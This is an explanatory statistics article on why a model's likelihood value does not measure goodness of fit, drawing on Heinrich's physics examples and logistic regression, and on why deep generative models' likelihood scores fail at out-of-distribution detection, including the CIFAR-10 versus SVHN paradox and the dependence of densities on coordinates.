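# Why a likelihood value does not measure goodness of fit, and what this means for out-of-distribution detection with deep generative models

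## Likelihood, goodness-of-fit tests and out-of-distribution detection

The likelihood of a model is the probability, or probability density, that the model assigns to observed data. Statisticians use it to estimate parameters and to compare models. Goodness of fit, by contrast, is whether a model describes the data adequately, judged without comparing it to a rival model. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the machine-learning task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than the training data. Some physicists have used the likelihood value to measure fit, and machine-learning researchers have used it to judge whether an input comes from the same source as the training data, but both uses can fail badly.

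### Likelihood, probability and density

*Statistics*, a chapter by Cowan and Lista (2025) in the Particle Data Group's reference work for physicists, defines the likelihood of a hypothesis H as P(x|H), the probability of data x under H, viewed as a function of H with x held fixed. When the hypotheses differ only in a parameter θ, this is the likelihood function L(θ), and the maximum likelihood estimate is the value of θ that maximizes it.

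Suppose a coin gives seven heads and three tails in some particular order. If θ is the chance of heads, the likelihood is L(θ) = θ⁷(1 − θ)³. It is highest at θ = 0.7, where the maximised likelihood is about 0.0022, compared with about 0.00098 for a fair coin. The ratio of these values means that the data are about 2.3 times as probable under the fitted coin as under the fair one. The value 0.0022 is harder to interpret on its own, because every further toss multiplies the likelihood by a number below one, so it shrinks as the data grow, however good the model. For this reason people work with logarithms, which turn the product over independent observations into a sum.

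In machine learning, "likelihood" usually means the probability or density p(x; θ) of one input x under a model with fixed parameters θ. Statisticians treat the same quantity as a function of θ, with the data held fixed.

For continuous data, the likelihood is a probability density rather than a probability, so it can exceed 1. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, for example, has a density of about 40 at its centre. The probability of a small region is approximately the density multiplied by the region's volume, while a larger region requires integration. An interval of width 0.001 around the centre therefore has a probability of about 40 × 0.001 = 0.04. The same holds for images, except that the region has thousands of dimensions.

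### How neural networks yield a likelihood

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns to represent the distribution of its training data. Four common kinds give a likelihood, each by a different method.

An autoregressive model predicts the colour values of an image one at a time, each from the values before it. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) describes an early example. For each colour value, the model assigns a probability to every possible level. The product of the probabilities of the actual levels is the probability of the whole image, rather than a probability density.

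A normalizing flow is an invertible function f that maps an image x to a noise vector z = f(x) of the same size, where the noise has a simple density p_Z, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of the image follows from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last term, the volume term, accounts for how f stretches the space around x. Where f expands a small region around x, that region covers more of the noise space and so contains more probability, which raises the density at x. Many experiments on OOD detection use Glow, a flow from 2018.

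A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates an image from a random code z. The probability of an image is then an average over all the codes that could have produced it, which costs too much to compute. A second network therefore proposes plausible codes, with distribution q(z|x), and these give a lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, a KL divergence, penalises a distribution of codes that differs from the prior p(z). Researchers use the bound as if it were the likelihood.

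Diffusion and flow-matching models turn noise into images gradually. In their deterministic form, a learned velocity field v(x, t) carries each noise vector along a smooth path from time 0 to time 1, where it becomes an image. Following the path backwards from an image x gives its noise vector z, and the log-likelihood of x is log p_Z(z) minus the integral of the divergence of v along the path. The divergence measures how fast the field spreads nearby points apart, so the integral is a continuous version of the volume term in a flow. By contrast, generative adversarial networks, which are trained to produce images that a second network mistakes for real ones, have no tractable likelihood, as Kim and Yoon (2026) point out in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*.

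The colour values in digital images are whole numbers from 0 to 255. A density can rise without limit at isolated points, so a density model could reach an arbitrarily high likelihood by placing narrow spikes on those numbers. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) explains the usual remedy, which is to add uniform noise between 0 and 1 to every value. Each image is then spread over a cube of volume one. The average log-density over that cube cannot exceed the logarithm of the total probability inside it, so spikes cannot give the density model a higher score than the corresponding model of discrete probabilities. The choice of noise still affects the score. In *Improved Techniques for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Diffusion ODEs* (2023), uniform noise gave poor likelihoods because it did not match the noise used in training.

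Papers usually report likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of colour values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, each of which takes 8 bits to store uncompressed. A model that reaches 3.5 bits per dimension could, in principle, compress images losslessly using an average of 3.5 bits per value. *Improving Flow Matching by Aligning Flow Divergence* (2026) reports 2.99 and 2.85 bits per dimension for flow-matching models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

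### Hypothesis tests and goodness of fit

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim about the distribution that produced the data. The tester picks a test statistic, a number computed from the data, and decides in advance which of its values will lead to rejection. The size of the test is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, and the power is the probability of rejecting it when a particular alternative is true. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of getting data that fit it as poorly as the observed data, or worse.

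A die rolled 60 times shows its six faces 3, 9, 11, 8, 10 and 19 times. The null hypothesis is that the die is fair, so the expected count for each face is ten. Pearson's chi-square statistic is the sum of the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count, which here is 13.6. Given the statistic's distribution for a fair die, the p-value is about 0.018, meaning that a fair die would produce counts at least this uneven in fewer than one experiment in fifty.

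This is a goodness-of-fit test because it specifies no alternative to the fair die, but it can't detect every departure from fairness. A machine that prints the numbers one to six in order, over and over, has a chi-square of zero, a perfect fit, because the statistic depends only on the counts. Cowan and Lista note that a goodness-of-fit statistic has high power against some alternatives and low power against others, so it may be worth using several. The likelihood under the fair-die model does worse than chi-square, because it equals (1/6)⁶⁰ for every possible sequence of 60 rolls, including 60 sixes.

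### Two readings of a low likelihood

Physicists often fit a complicated model to data in several dimensions, where sorting the data into bins for a chi-square test works poorly. The fit maximises the likelihood, so they already have the maximum value. Heinrich's 2003 conference paper, *Pitfalls of Goodness-of-Fit from Likelihood*, describes how many then used this value to judge the fit: "the smaller the likelihood, the worse the g.o.f." To get a p-value, they simulated many data sets from the fitted model and checked how often the maximised likelihood was lower for the simulated data than for the real data. Several respected textbooks for particle physicists recommended the method. Eadie and colleagues had warned in a 1971 book that the maximised likelihood carries little information as a test statistic, but Heinrich found the method still in use three decades later.

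The reasoning in machine learning is similar. A classifier can be confidently wrong about an input unlike anything in its training set, so in 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed using a density model to screen inputs before they reach the classifier. Training raises the density on the training data, and because a density must integrate to one, it must fall elsewhere. Foreign inputs are rare or absent in the training data, so their density should be low. In practice, one trains the model, freezes it, chooses a threshold using in-distribution data and flags any input whose log-likelihood, called the likelihood score, falls below the threshold. The method is appealing largely because it needs no examples of foreign inputs, and nobody can list in advance everything a deployed system will encounter.

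Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, already had a theoretical reason to doubt the rule. In high dimensions, the most likely points can lie outside the typical set, which is the set of outcomes that have near-average log-probability and together hold almost all the probability. The paper's experiments gave a more direct reason to doubt the rule.

### The failure reported in 2018

Three groups reported in the last months of 2018 that a deep generative model can assign higher likelihood to images unlike its training data than to images like it. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10 and then scored images from SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and SVHN images averaged 2.389, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood.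 Each image has 3,072 colour values, so a compressor built from this model would need about 10,600 bits for an average CIFAR-10 test image but only about 7,300 for an average SVHN image.

A second Glow model, trained on the clothing images of FashionMNIST, also assigned higher likelihood to images from a different dataset. It averaged 1.833 bits per dimension on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 2.958 on its own test set, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. A model trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, assigned higher likelihood to SVHN than to CelebA. A model trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet assigned higher likelihood to SVHN than to ImageNet, and also to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though by a smaller margin.

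Nalisnick and colleagues checked several simple explanations for SVHN's higher likelihoods. The whole histogram of SVHN scores sat to the right of the CIFAR-10 scores, so a few unusual images were not responsible. An autoregressive PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same pattern, so the architecture was not responsible either. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models changed almost nothing. The gap was also present throughout training, so stopping early would not have avoided it. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

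The other two groups measured how much detection suffered. They used the AUROC, the probability that a random in-distribution input gets a more normal score than a random OOD input. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a lower value means the ranking is reversed. Choi and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.075 for Glow on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, so the SVHN image got the more normal score in over nine pairs out of ten. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, got 0.158 with PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model. Catching 95 per cent of the SVHN images with their detector would have meant falsely flagging 98.8 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images.

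| Trained on | OOD inputs | Model | AUROC of likelihood score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Glow | 0.075 | Choi and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | PixelCNN++ | 0.158 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | PixelCNN++ | 0.524 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Scene photographs (Places365) | PixelCNN++ | 0.748 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | PixelCNN++ | 1.000 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
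| FashionMNIST | MNIST | VAE | 0.423 | Choi and colleagues |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | VAE | 1.000 | Choi and colleagues |

The score separates Gaussian noise from photographs perfectly and does fairly well on scene photographs. Between digits and clothing, however, it fails in only one direction. With a VAE trained on digits, the score flags every clothing image as out-of-distribution, but with one trained on clothing, it rates digits as slightly more normal than clothing. Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same asymmetry with Glow, where a model trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to SVHN images. Any explanation of the failure has to account for this asymmetry, because a model that merely confused the two kinds of image would be expected to fail in both directions.

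Newer models have the same problem. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, report a likelihood AUROC of 0.105 for a flow-matching model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, and 0.980 with the data sets swapped. This effect is now called the likelihood paradox. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes likelihood scoring as a central paradigm for detection with generative models.

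### One null hypothesis, two settings

The physicist's check and the OOD detector have more in common than a shared disappointment. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, write OOD detection as a test on a single input x. With "~" for "comes from", the hypotheses are:

H₀: x ~ P
H₁: x ~ Q, for some Q other than P

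P is the distribution behind the training data, and H₀ is the hypothesis that x came from P. The test statistic φ(x) can be any function of x. The likelihood test uses φ(x) = log p_θ(x), where p_θ is the trained model's estimate of P, and rejects H₀ when φ(x) falls below a constant k. The test's power is the share of foreign inputs it flags, and its size is the share of normal inputs it flags by mistake. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots power against size as k varies. Since the tester does not specify Q, the distribution of foreign inputs, this is a goodness-of-fit test with a sample of one.

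The physicist's null hypothesis is that observations x₁, …, x_n came from p(x; θ) for some value of θ. The test statistic is the maximised log-likelihood, and a low value leads to rejection, as in OOD detection. Both tests use the probability of the data under p as evidence of whether the data came from p. The physicist trusts the data, so a low value is a reason to doubt the model. The operator of an OOD detector instead trusts the model and doubts the input. That trust may be misplaced, because H₀ concerns the true distribution P, while the score is computed from the estimate p_θ.

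The settings also differ in four respects, any of which could keep a classical result from carrying over.

A physicist usually has many observations of a few quantities each, such as a thousand particle lifetimes, and can compare their distribution with the one the model predicts. An OOD detector typically has one image with thousands of colour values. Choi and colleagues give the example of an online prediction service, where each anonymous user may send a single input. Some detectors judge inputs in batches, but a screening system has to judge each input as it arrives.

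In the classical case, the parameters are fitted to the same data that are used to test the model. Fitting brings the model closer to those data, and the test has to allow for that. For example, a chi-square test on a histogram with N bins and a fixed total has N − 1 degrees of freedom, minus one for each fitted parameter. A deployed neural model's weights are frozen before it scores an image, so the image has not influenced them. A defect that comes from using the same data twice therefore cannot affect the score in the same way.

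Classical tests mostly take their thresholds from theory. Chi-square tests use the chi-square distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the observed and predicted cumulative distributions, and in large samples this gap has a known distribution, whatever continuous distribution is being tested. OOD detectors set the threshold empirically, for instance at the value that 5 per cent of held-out normal images fall below. Because the threshold comes from real images, the false-alarm rate stays near 5 per cent even if the density model is poor, but a poor model makes the detector miss more OOD images.

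Finally, the textbook families are inflexible. Heinrich's main example, the exponential distribution of decay times, has a single parameter, the mean lifetime, which determines the whole curve. The Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 stacks 24 coupling layers, each parameterized by a neural network with 400 hidden units. Such a model can fit its training distribution far more closely than an exponential curve fits most data. But the training images directly constrain the model only in the regions where they lie, and an OOD detector has to use it to evaluate inputs from outside those regions.

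## Why a fitted model's likelihood can merely restate its parameter estimates

The physicists' check fails most plainly for the exponential distribution of decay times. The density of a decay time t is (1/τ)e^(−t/τ), where τ is the mean lifetime. For N observed times, the negative log-likelihood is

−ln L = Σ (ln τ + tᵢ/τ)

The value of τ that minimises this is the sample mean, τ̂. At that value the second terms add up to exactly N, whatever the individual times are, so Heinrich obtains

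−ln Lmax = N(1 + ln τ̂)

The maximised likelihood depends on the data only through their mean. Suppose ten particles decay after 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2.1, 2.8, 3.9 and 6.6 microseconds. These times look exponential, with many short lifetimes and a few long ones. Their mean is 2, so −ln Lmax is 10(1 + ln 2), or 16.93. Now suppose all ten decay after exactly 2 microseconds. No exponential process would behave like this, but the mean is still 2 and −ln Lmax is still 16.93.

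The p-value, the share of simulated data sets with a lower maximised likelihood than the real data set, doesn't measure fit either. The simulated data come from an exponential distribution with mean τ̂, and by the formula their maximised likelihood is lower exactly when their own mean is above τ̂. A sample's mean exceeds the true mean about half the time, so the p-value is 0.458 for ten lifetimes and 0.487 for a hundred, whatever the lifetimes are. Heinrich thinks these reasonable-looking values helped the method survive, because p-values close to 0 or 100 per cent would have made people investigate.

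The normal distribution has the same defect. When both its mean and its standard deviation σ are estimated from the data, −ln Lmax = (N/2)(1 + ln 2πσ̂²), which depends on the data only through the estimated standard deviation σ̂. Heinrich gives the scaled gamma, beta, log-normal and geometric distributions as further examples.

### The identity behind the example

All these distributions belong to a large class that statisticians call exponential families. The density of an exponential family has the form

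p(x; θ) = h(x) exp(θ·T(x) − A(θ))

Here T(x) is a short list of quantities computed from x, such as x and x² for the normal distribution, and θ holds one parameter for each of them. A(θ) makes the density integrate to one, and h(x) is a factor that does not involve the parameters. If T̄ is the average of T over n observations, then

−(1/n) ln L = A(θ) − θ·T̄ − (1/n) Σ ln h(xᵢ)

*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the slope of this expression with respect to θ as the model's expected value of T minus the observed value. At the maximum the slope is zero, so the expected and observed values are equal. Fitting an exponential family therefore means choosing the parameters that reproduce the sample averages of T.

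The entropy of the fitted model is the average of −ln p(x; θ̂) over the model's own distribution. Writing E for that average, *On Rényi and Tsallis entropies and divergences for exponential families* (2011) gives it as

H(θ̂) = A(θ̂) − θ̂·E[T(x)] − E[ln h(x)]

Because E[T(x)] equals T̄ after fitting, the terms in A and θ̂ are the same in both expressions. Subtracting one from the other leaves

−(1/n) ln Lmax = H(θ̂) + E[ln h(x)] − (1/n) Σ ln h(xᵢ)

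If h is constant, the last two terms cancel, leaving only the entropy. They also cancel if ln h is a linear combination of the quantities in T, as in the log-normal case, because the fit then matches the average of ln h too. An exponential distribution has entropy 1 + ln τ, which is Heinrich's formula for a single event. *k-MLE* (2012) also connects the maximum average log-likelihood to entropy. A physicist who computes the maximised likelihood thus learns how spread out the fitted curve is, which the parameter estimates already determine.

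Comparing parameter values within the family gives no more information about fit. *Laws of thermodynamics for exponential families* (2025) shows that the difference in average loss between the best-fitting member and any other depends only on the averages of T. For ten lifetimes with a mean of 2, the log-likelihood is 0.72 higher at τ = 2 than at τ = 3, whether the lifetimes look exponential or are all identical.

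When h varies in some other way, the likelihood contains some information about fit. The Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, has h(x) = 1/x!. Ten counts with a mean of 2 should give a −ln Lmax of around 17.05, which is ten times the entropy of the fitted model. If five counts are 0 and five are 4, the value is 22.03, a sign that the counts vary too much. If all ten are 2, the value is 13.07, and a physicist who checks only for low likelihoods would call the fit excellent even though the counts vary too little. Heinrich's example is a normal distribution with a known σ, where only the mean is fitted. The maximised likelihood then depends on how the sample variance compares with σ², but it still provides no check on the shape of the distribution.

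In *Evaluating quality of fit in Unbinned Maximum Likelihood Fitting*, Kinoshita found that Heinrich's result, in which the parameter estimates completely determine the likelihood, is a special case. However, the likelihood often depends partly on the estimates, and this can happen whatever the data's true distribution.

### Logistic regression on single outcomes

Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has heart disease, from variables like age and blood pressure. The usual measure of fit is the deviance, which is twice the difference in log-likelihood between a saturated model, flexible enough to reproduce the data exactly, and the fitted model. If each patient has a different combination of predictor values, the saturated model predicts every outcome with certainty and has a log-likelihood of zero. The deviance is then −2 ln L, where L is the fitted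 model's likelihood, as Rocke (2017) notes in *Goodness of Fit in Logistic Regression*.

Logistic regression has the exponential-family form with h = 1, so the identity applies. With μ̂ₖ for the fitted probability of a "yes" from patient k, the deviance is

D = −2 Σ [μ̂ₖ ln μ̂ₖ + (1 − μ̂ₖ) ln(1 − μ̂ₖ)]

The formula no longer contains the outcomes, which affect the deviance only through the fitted probabilities. Suppose 30 out of 100 patients are ill and the model contains only a constant, so it gives every patient a 0.3 probability of illness. The deviance is 122.2 whether the illness occurs at random or only in the 30 oldest patients.

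Tygert and Ward (2013), in *Testing goodness-of-fit for logistic regression*, demonstrated this on real data. They fitted constant-only models to data sets of 575 and 609 people and calculated p-values from four million simulations. The deviance gave p-values of 0.516 and 0.519. They then sorted the people by the risk estimated from all the available variables and compared running totals of the observed and expected outcomes. This test gave p-values of 0.00001 and at most 0.0000003, showing that the models fitted very badly, which the deviance had not detected.

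The values near one half arise for the same reason as Heinrich's. With a constant-only model, the deviance depends only on the proportion of "yes" outcomes, and about half of the simulated data sets have a more even split than the real one. The p-value need not be near 0.5. A smaller data set in the same study had 20 "yes" outcomes among 39, and its p-value was 0.248. This is the binomial probability of drawing 19 or 20 "yes" outcomes, the two most even splits, so it is no more informative about fit than 0.5 would have been.

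Some analysts compare the deviance with a chi-square distribution instead of simulating, which is worse. With n observations and few parameters, that distribution has a mean of about n. A correct model of 1,000 fair coin tosses has a deviance of about 1,386, so the test rejects it. If every probability is 0.1 instead, a correct model has a deviance of about 650, and the test will accept almost any model. *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (Ebrahim and El-Kotory, 2026) found both problems using 10,000 simulated data sets per scenario. The deviance test sometimes rejected correct models far too often and sometimes had almost no power.

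The deviance does measure fit when many people share the same predictor values, because the saturated model then has one proportion per group instead of one per person. Rocke fitted a model with three yes-or-no predictors to data on 609 people, once as individual outcomes and once as eight groups. The coefficients were identical, but the deviance was 414.05 for the individual outcomes and 9.14 for the groups. Only the grouped deviance can usefully be compared with a chi-square distribution, and the comparison gives a p-value of 0.058. But grouping is often impossible. For example, the 189 births in Rodríguez's *Regression Diagnostics for Binary Data* have 182 different combinations of predictors.

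### Where the evidence about fit lies

A sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that contains all the information about a model's parameters, assuming that the model is right. In an exponential family the averages T̄ are sufficient, and Strimmer Lab's *Optimality properties and conclusion* notes that the maximum likelihood estimates are too. Once we know the sufficient statistic, the model's predictions for the rest of the data don't depend on its parameters. The rest of the data can therefore show whether the family is wrong, while the sufficient statistic is mostly used to pick a member of it.

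The sufficient statistic for the ten decay times is their total, 20 microseconds. An exponential model makes every way of dividing 20 microseconds among ten particles equally likely, whatever the value of τ. One measure of how uneven a division is is the sum of the squared times, which averages 72.7 over random divisions. The exponential-looking times above give a typical 76.1, but ten times of exactly 2 microseconds each give 40, the lowest sum possible. The maximised likelihood is the same for every division, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

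This procedure is called co-sufficient sampling. The tester generates new data sets with the same sufficient statistic as the real one, then compares them with the real data using any test statistic. *Testing goodness-of-fit and conditional independence with approximate co-sufficient sampling* (2020) explains that the test is valid whichever test statistic is used, but the method needs a compact sufficient statistic, which few models have. Even in logistic regression, if the predictors are continuous, the sufficient statistic usually determines every outcome, so each new data set is a copy of the original and the test has no power.

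*Conditioning on posterior samples for flexible frequentist goodness-of-fit testing* (2025) also lists latent-variable models, which include VAEs, among its problem cases. For a large neural network, there is generally no summary much shorter than the training set. Heinrich's identity therefore doesn't apply to such a network, but the simple remedy doesn't either.

### When the likelihood has no maximum

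An exponential curve is too inflexible for its likelihood to reveal a bad fit. The likelihood of a very flexible model can grow without limit even while the model remains poor.

The textbook case is a mixture of two normal distributions with equal weights. One has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other is centred on a single data point, and its standard deviation σ is fitted. As σ shrinks, the density at that point rises towards infinity. The log-likelihood of each other point is at most ln 2, or 0.69, lower than under a standard normal distribution, because that distribution still makes up half of the mixture. Maximising the likelihood therefore favours a model that has memorised one point. Once the spike is narrow, every tenfold reduction in σ adds 2.3 to the log-likelihood, or about 7,070 for an image with 3,072 colour values.

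Such collapses still happen in neural networks. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) counted a predicted mixture component as collapsed if its standard deviation fell below a small threshold. In an existing model with three or six components, 5 to 10 per cent of the predicted components collapsed. The paper's own model avoided collapse at those sizes, but with twelve components 47.9 per cent collapsed until training included a penalty on the variances.

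VAEs can fail in the same way if they use normal distributions for their outputs. In *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models*, Mattei and Frellsen (2018) proved that this can happen even when the decoder has a single hidden unit. Their decoder uses the same training image as the mean for every code. For half of the codes, the variance shrinks to zero, which makes the likelihood infinite in the limit. For the other half, the variance stays at one, so the other training images keep a nonzero density. The resulting model has one symmetrical peak around one image and is useless for generating anything else. Setting a minimum variance limits the likelihood, and the likelihood of discrete data is already limited because no probability exceeds one. For ordinary digital images, adding uniform noise, as Theis and colleagues recommended, has a similar effect.

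Held-out data reveal a spike on one training image, because they get a much lower likelihood. *Manifold overfitting* is harder to notice. Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and many researchers believe that they lie on or near a surface, or manifold, of far fewer dimensions. If so, a model's density can become arbitrarily high along the whole surface, including at held-out images. *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2022) proved that this can happen while the model approaches any smooth distribution on that surface, including a wrong one.

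The simplest example has data at only two points, −1 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. The model places a narrow normal distribution on each point and has to learn the two weights. Suppose it wrongly gives −1 a weight of 0.8. This lowers the average log-likelihood by 0.58 compared with the right weights, but halving the width of both peaks raises it by 0.69, so the wrong model with narrower peaks gets the higher likelihood. More data don't help, because every new observation falls on one of the same two points. Held-out data also get a high likelihood, so comparing training and test scores does not reveal the error.

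The theorem shows that a high likelihood is compatible with a wrong distribution, but not that training will produce one. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues rely on experiments for that. A VAE trained on the two-point data gave the point 1 a probability of 0.53 instead of 0.7. In later tests, they compressed each image to a code of 20 numbers and trained a second model on the codes, which removes the mismatch in dimension. They measured quality by FID, a distance between generated and real images for which lower is better. On SVHN, a set of house-number images, a VAE alone scored 311.5, and adding a flow trained on its codes reduced this to 52.9. A larger VAE trained on images with added Gaussian noise, a common remedy, scored 302.2. These were weak image models, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to better ones.

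Manifold overfitting is a good reason not to treat a high average likelihood as proof that a network has learned its training distribution, but it explains the failure on SVHN less convincingly. In the theorem's limit, the density falls to zero away from the training manifold, so SVHN images should get low likelihoods unless they lie on that manifold.

### What carries over to a frozen network

Heinrich's circularity does not carry over to the standard OOD detector, whose parameters are frozen before it sees the new input. In this setting, the likelihood is more informative even for the exponential distribution. If τ is frozen at 2 and a new lifetime is 20, the chance of a likelihood this low or lower is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, and the detector flags it. Nalisnick and colleagues scored SVHN with a Glow model that had not trained on it, so circularity can't explain their result.

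A neural density also does not reduce to a few sample averages. In an exponential family with constant h, fitting makes the average negative log-likelihood of the data equal the model's entropy. This equality need not hold for a neural network, and it clearly fails for language models. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) reported that the entropy per word of generated text rises as the text gets longer. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested models with up to about 70 billion parameters and found that the entropy of their output exceeded their average loss on human text. According to its fitted trends, making a model ten times as large would shrink this gap by only about 11 per cent on ordinary text and by about half on computer code.

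This gap between entropy and loss is evidence of misfit, but it cannot appear in an exponential family fitted by maximum likelihood, even when the model fits badly. Cao and colleagues describe a theoretical correction that raises the probability of each whole text to some power and rescales the results to sum to one. The corrected models form an exponential family in which T is the original log-probability. Fitting the power by maximum likelihood would therefore make entropy and loss equal, and comparing them would no longer reveal misfit.

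The circularity returns if the data being scored have influenced the model, most obviously when they are the training data. In Kinoshita's simulations, fitting raised the total log-likelihood of the data by about 0.5 per parameter above its value at the true parameters. That increase hardly matters for a particle lifetime, but it can be much larger for a network that can memorise its training images, so a high score on a training image may only mean that the network was trained on it.

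Even slight contamination of the training data has a similar effect. Suppose 1 per cent of the training images are of the kind that the detector should catch. An ideal density model would learn them as 1 per cent of its distribution, so their log-likelihood would be at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, lower than under a model trained only on such images. Their rarity would therefore barely affect their scores. For comparison, the average log-likelihoods of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images in Nalisnick and colleagues' experiment differed by about 3,300 bits.

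Refitting the model to each test input brings back Heinrich's problem. Re-estimating the exponential model's τ from the single lifetime of 20 gives τ = 20 and raises the p-value from 0.00005 to e⁻¹, or 0.37. The p-value would be 0.37 for any other lifetime too. A flexible density could place a spike on the new input, giving it as high a likelihood as the fit allows. Some detectors refit part of a VAE to each input, but they score the improvement in likelihood, called likelihood regret, instead of the refitted likelihood.

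## Why the likelihood of an input depends on the coordinates

Freezing the model removes the circularity, but the physicists' check has another defect that does not come from fitting. Because the likelihood of continuous data is a density, it depends on the coordinates in which people record the data. Suppose an invertible function f converts x to new coordinates y = f(x). The density at the same point becomes

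p_Y(y) = p_X(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

Normalizing flows use this change-of-variables formula. The determinant is larger where f spreads points further apart, which lowers the density there. But here only the description of the data changes, and every event keeps its probability.

Heinrich applies the formula to the exponential decay times by substituting t = x², which amounts to recording the square root of each time. The maximised likelihood becomes

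−ln Lmax = N(1 + ln τ̂) − Σ ln(2√tᵢ)

Transforming the data leaves the estimate τ̂ unchanged but adds a data-dependent term to the supposed measure of fit. Ten exponential-looking lifetimes with a mean of 2 microseconds and ten lifetimes of exactly 2 both gave a negative log-likelihood of 16.93. Recorded as square roots, they give 9.28 and 6.53, so the identical lifetimes have the higher likelihood. Recorded as squares, they give 25.29 and 30.79, so the exponential-looking lifetimes do. Since the physicist can choose any transformation, Heinrich concludes that the statistic can be "more or less anything at all".

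A change of coordinates can also reverse which of two events has the higher density. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (Amram, Letizia and Kuusela, 2026) points out that the exponential density peaks at zero, while the density of the square root is zero there. With τ fixed at 2, a decay after 0.01 microseconds has a density of 0.50 and a decay after 2 microseconds has a density of 0.18. After taking square roots of the lifetimes, the densities are 0.10 and 0.52. A detector that flags the 5 per cent of events with the lowest density would flag the 0.01-microsecond decay if it used square roots, but not if it used microseconds.

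Changing coordinates with the model's cumulative distribution function (CDF) removes all differences in likelihood. The CDF converts each value to the probability of getting that value or a lower one. For τ = 2, it is u = 1 − e^(−t/2). Under the model, u is uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere, and every lifetime and every data set has a likelihood of 1. Raja's *A Measure of the Goodness of Fit in Unbinned Likelihood Fits* uses this transformation to show that the likelihood value alone cannot measure fit. The transformation also works in many dimensions if we apply it to each coordinate in turn, using that coordinate's CDF given the ones before it.

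### Which changes alter the ranking

Many changes of coordinates do not affect out-of-distribution detection. Dividing the 3,072 colour values of a small image by 256, so that they run from 0 to 1, raises every log-density by 3,072 × ln 256, or about 17,035 nats (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). The log-density of an image at 3.5 bits per dimension goes from −7,453 to +9,582. The ranking of images stays the same, and a threshold set on in-distribution images moves by the same amount as the log-densities.

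*Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues, 2022) notes that every linear change of coordinates keeps the inputs in the same order of likelihood, including the usual subtraction of the mean and division by the standard deviation. A nonlinear change can reorder the inputs because it stretches some regions more than others.

Image files typically store something close to the square root of the light intensity, and this choice of coordinates affects the density. Suppose two images have equal density when described by light intensity, but one is ten times as bright at every pixel. When the images are described by square roots, the brighter one has the higher log-density, by 1.66 bits per colour value. The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN in Nalisnick and colleagues' experiment was smaller, at 1.075 bits per colour value.

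### A perfect density model is not enough

Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that a detector would have this problem even if it learned the true density exactly. They compare anomaly detection to classification. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after an invertible conversion to another format, and an ideal classifier for the new format could undo the conversion first. Similarly, they propose that, given unlimited data and model capacity, no continuous invertible change of representation should alter which inputs count as anomalies.

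Probabilities satisfy this principle, because a region that contains 5 per cent of the data still contains 5 per cent after the change of coordinates. But infinitely many regions contain 5 per cent of the data, so a detector needs a rule for choosing one. Choosing the region of lowest density violates the principle, and Le Lan and Dinh prove that the violation can be arbitrarily severe.

Their first proposition is that a change of coordinates can give every point any density one chooses. Let p be the true density, positive everywhere on a convex space, and let s be the desired density, a continuous function that never falls below some positive number. The map leaves all the coordinates alone except the last, x_D, which it replaces with

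z_D = ∫₀^(x_D) p(x₁, …, x_(D−1), t) / s(x₁, …, x_(D−1), t) dt

The stretch factor is the derivative of z_D with respect to x_D, which is p/s. Dividing p by p/s gives s. For an image, this change of coordinates alters only one of the 3,072 colour values, by an amount that depends on the others.

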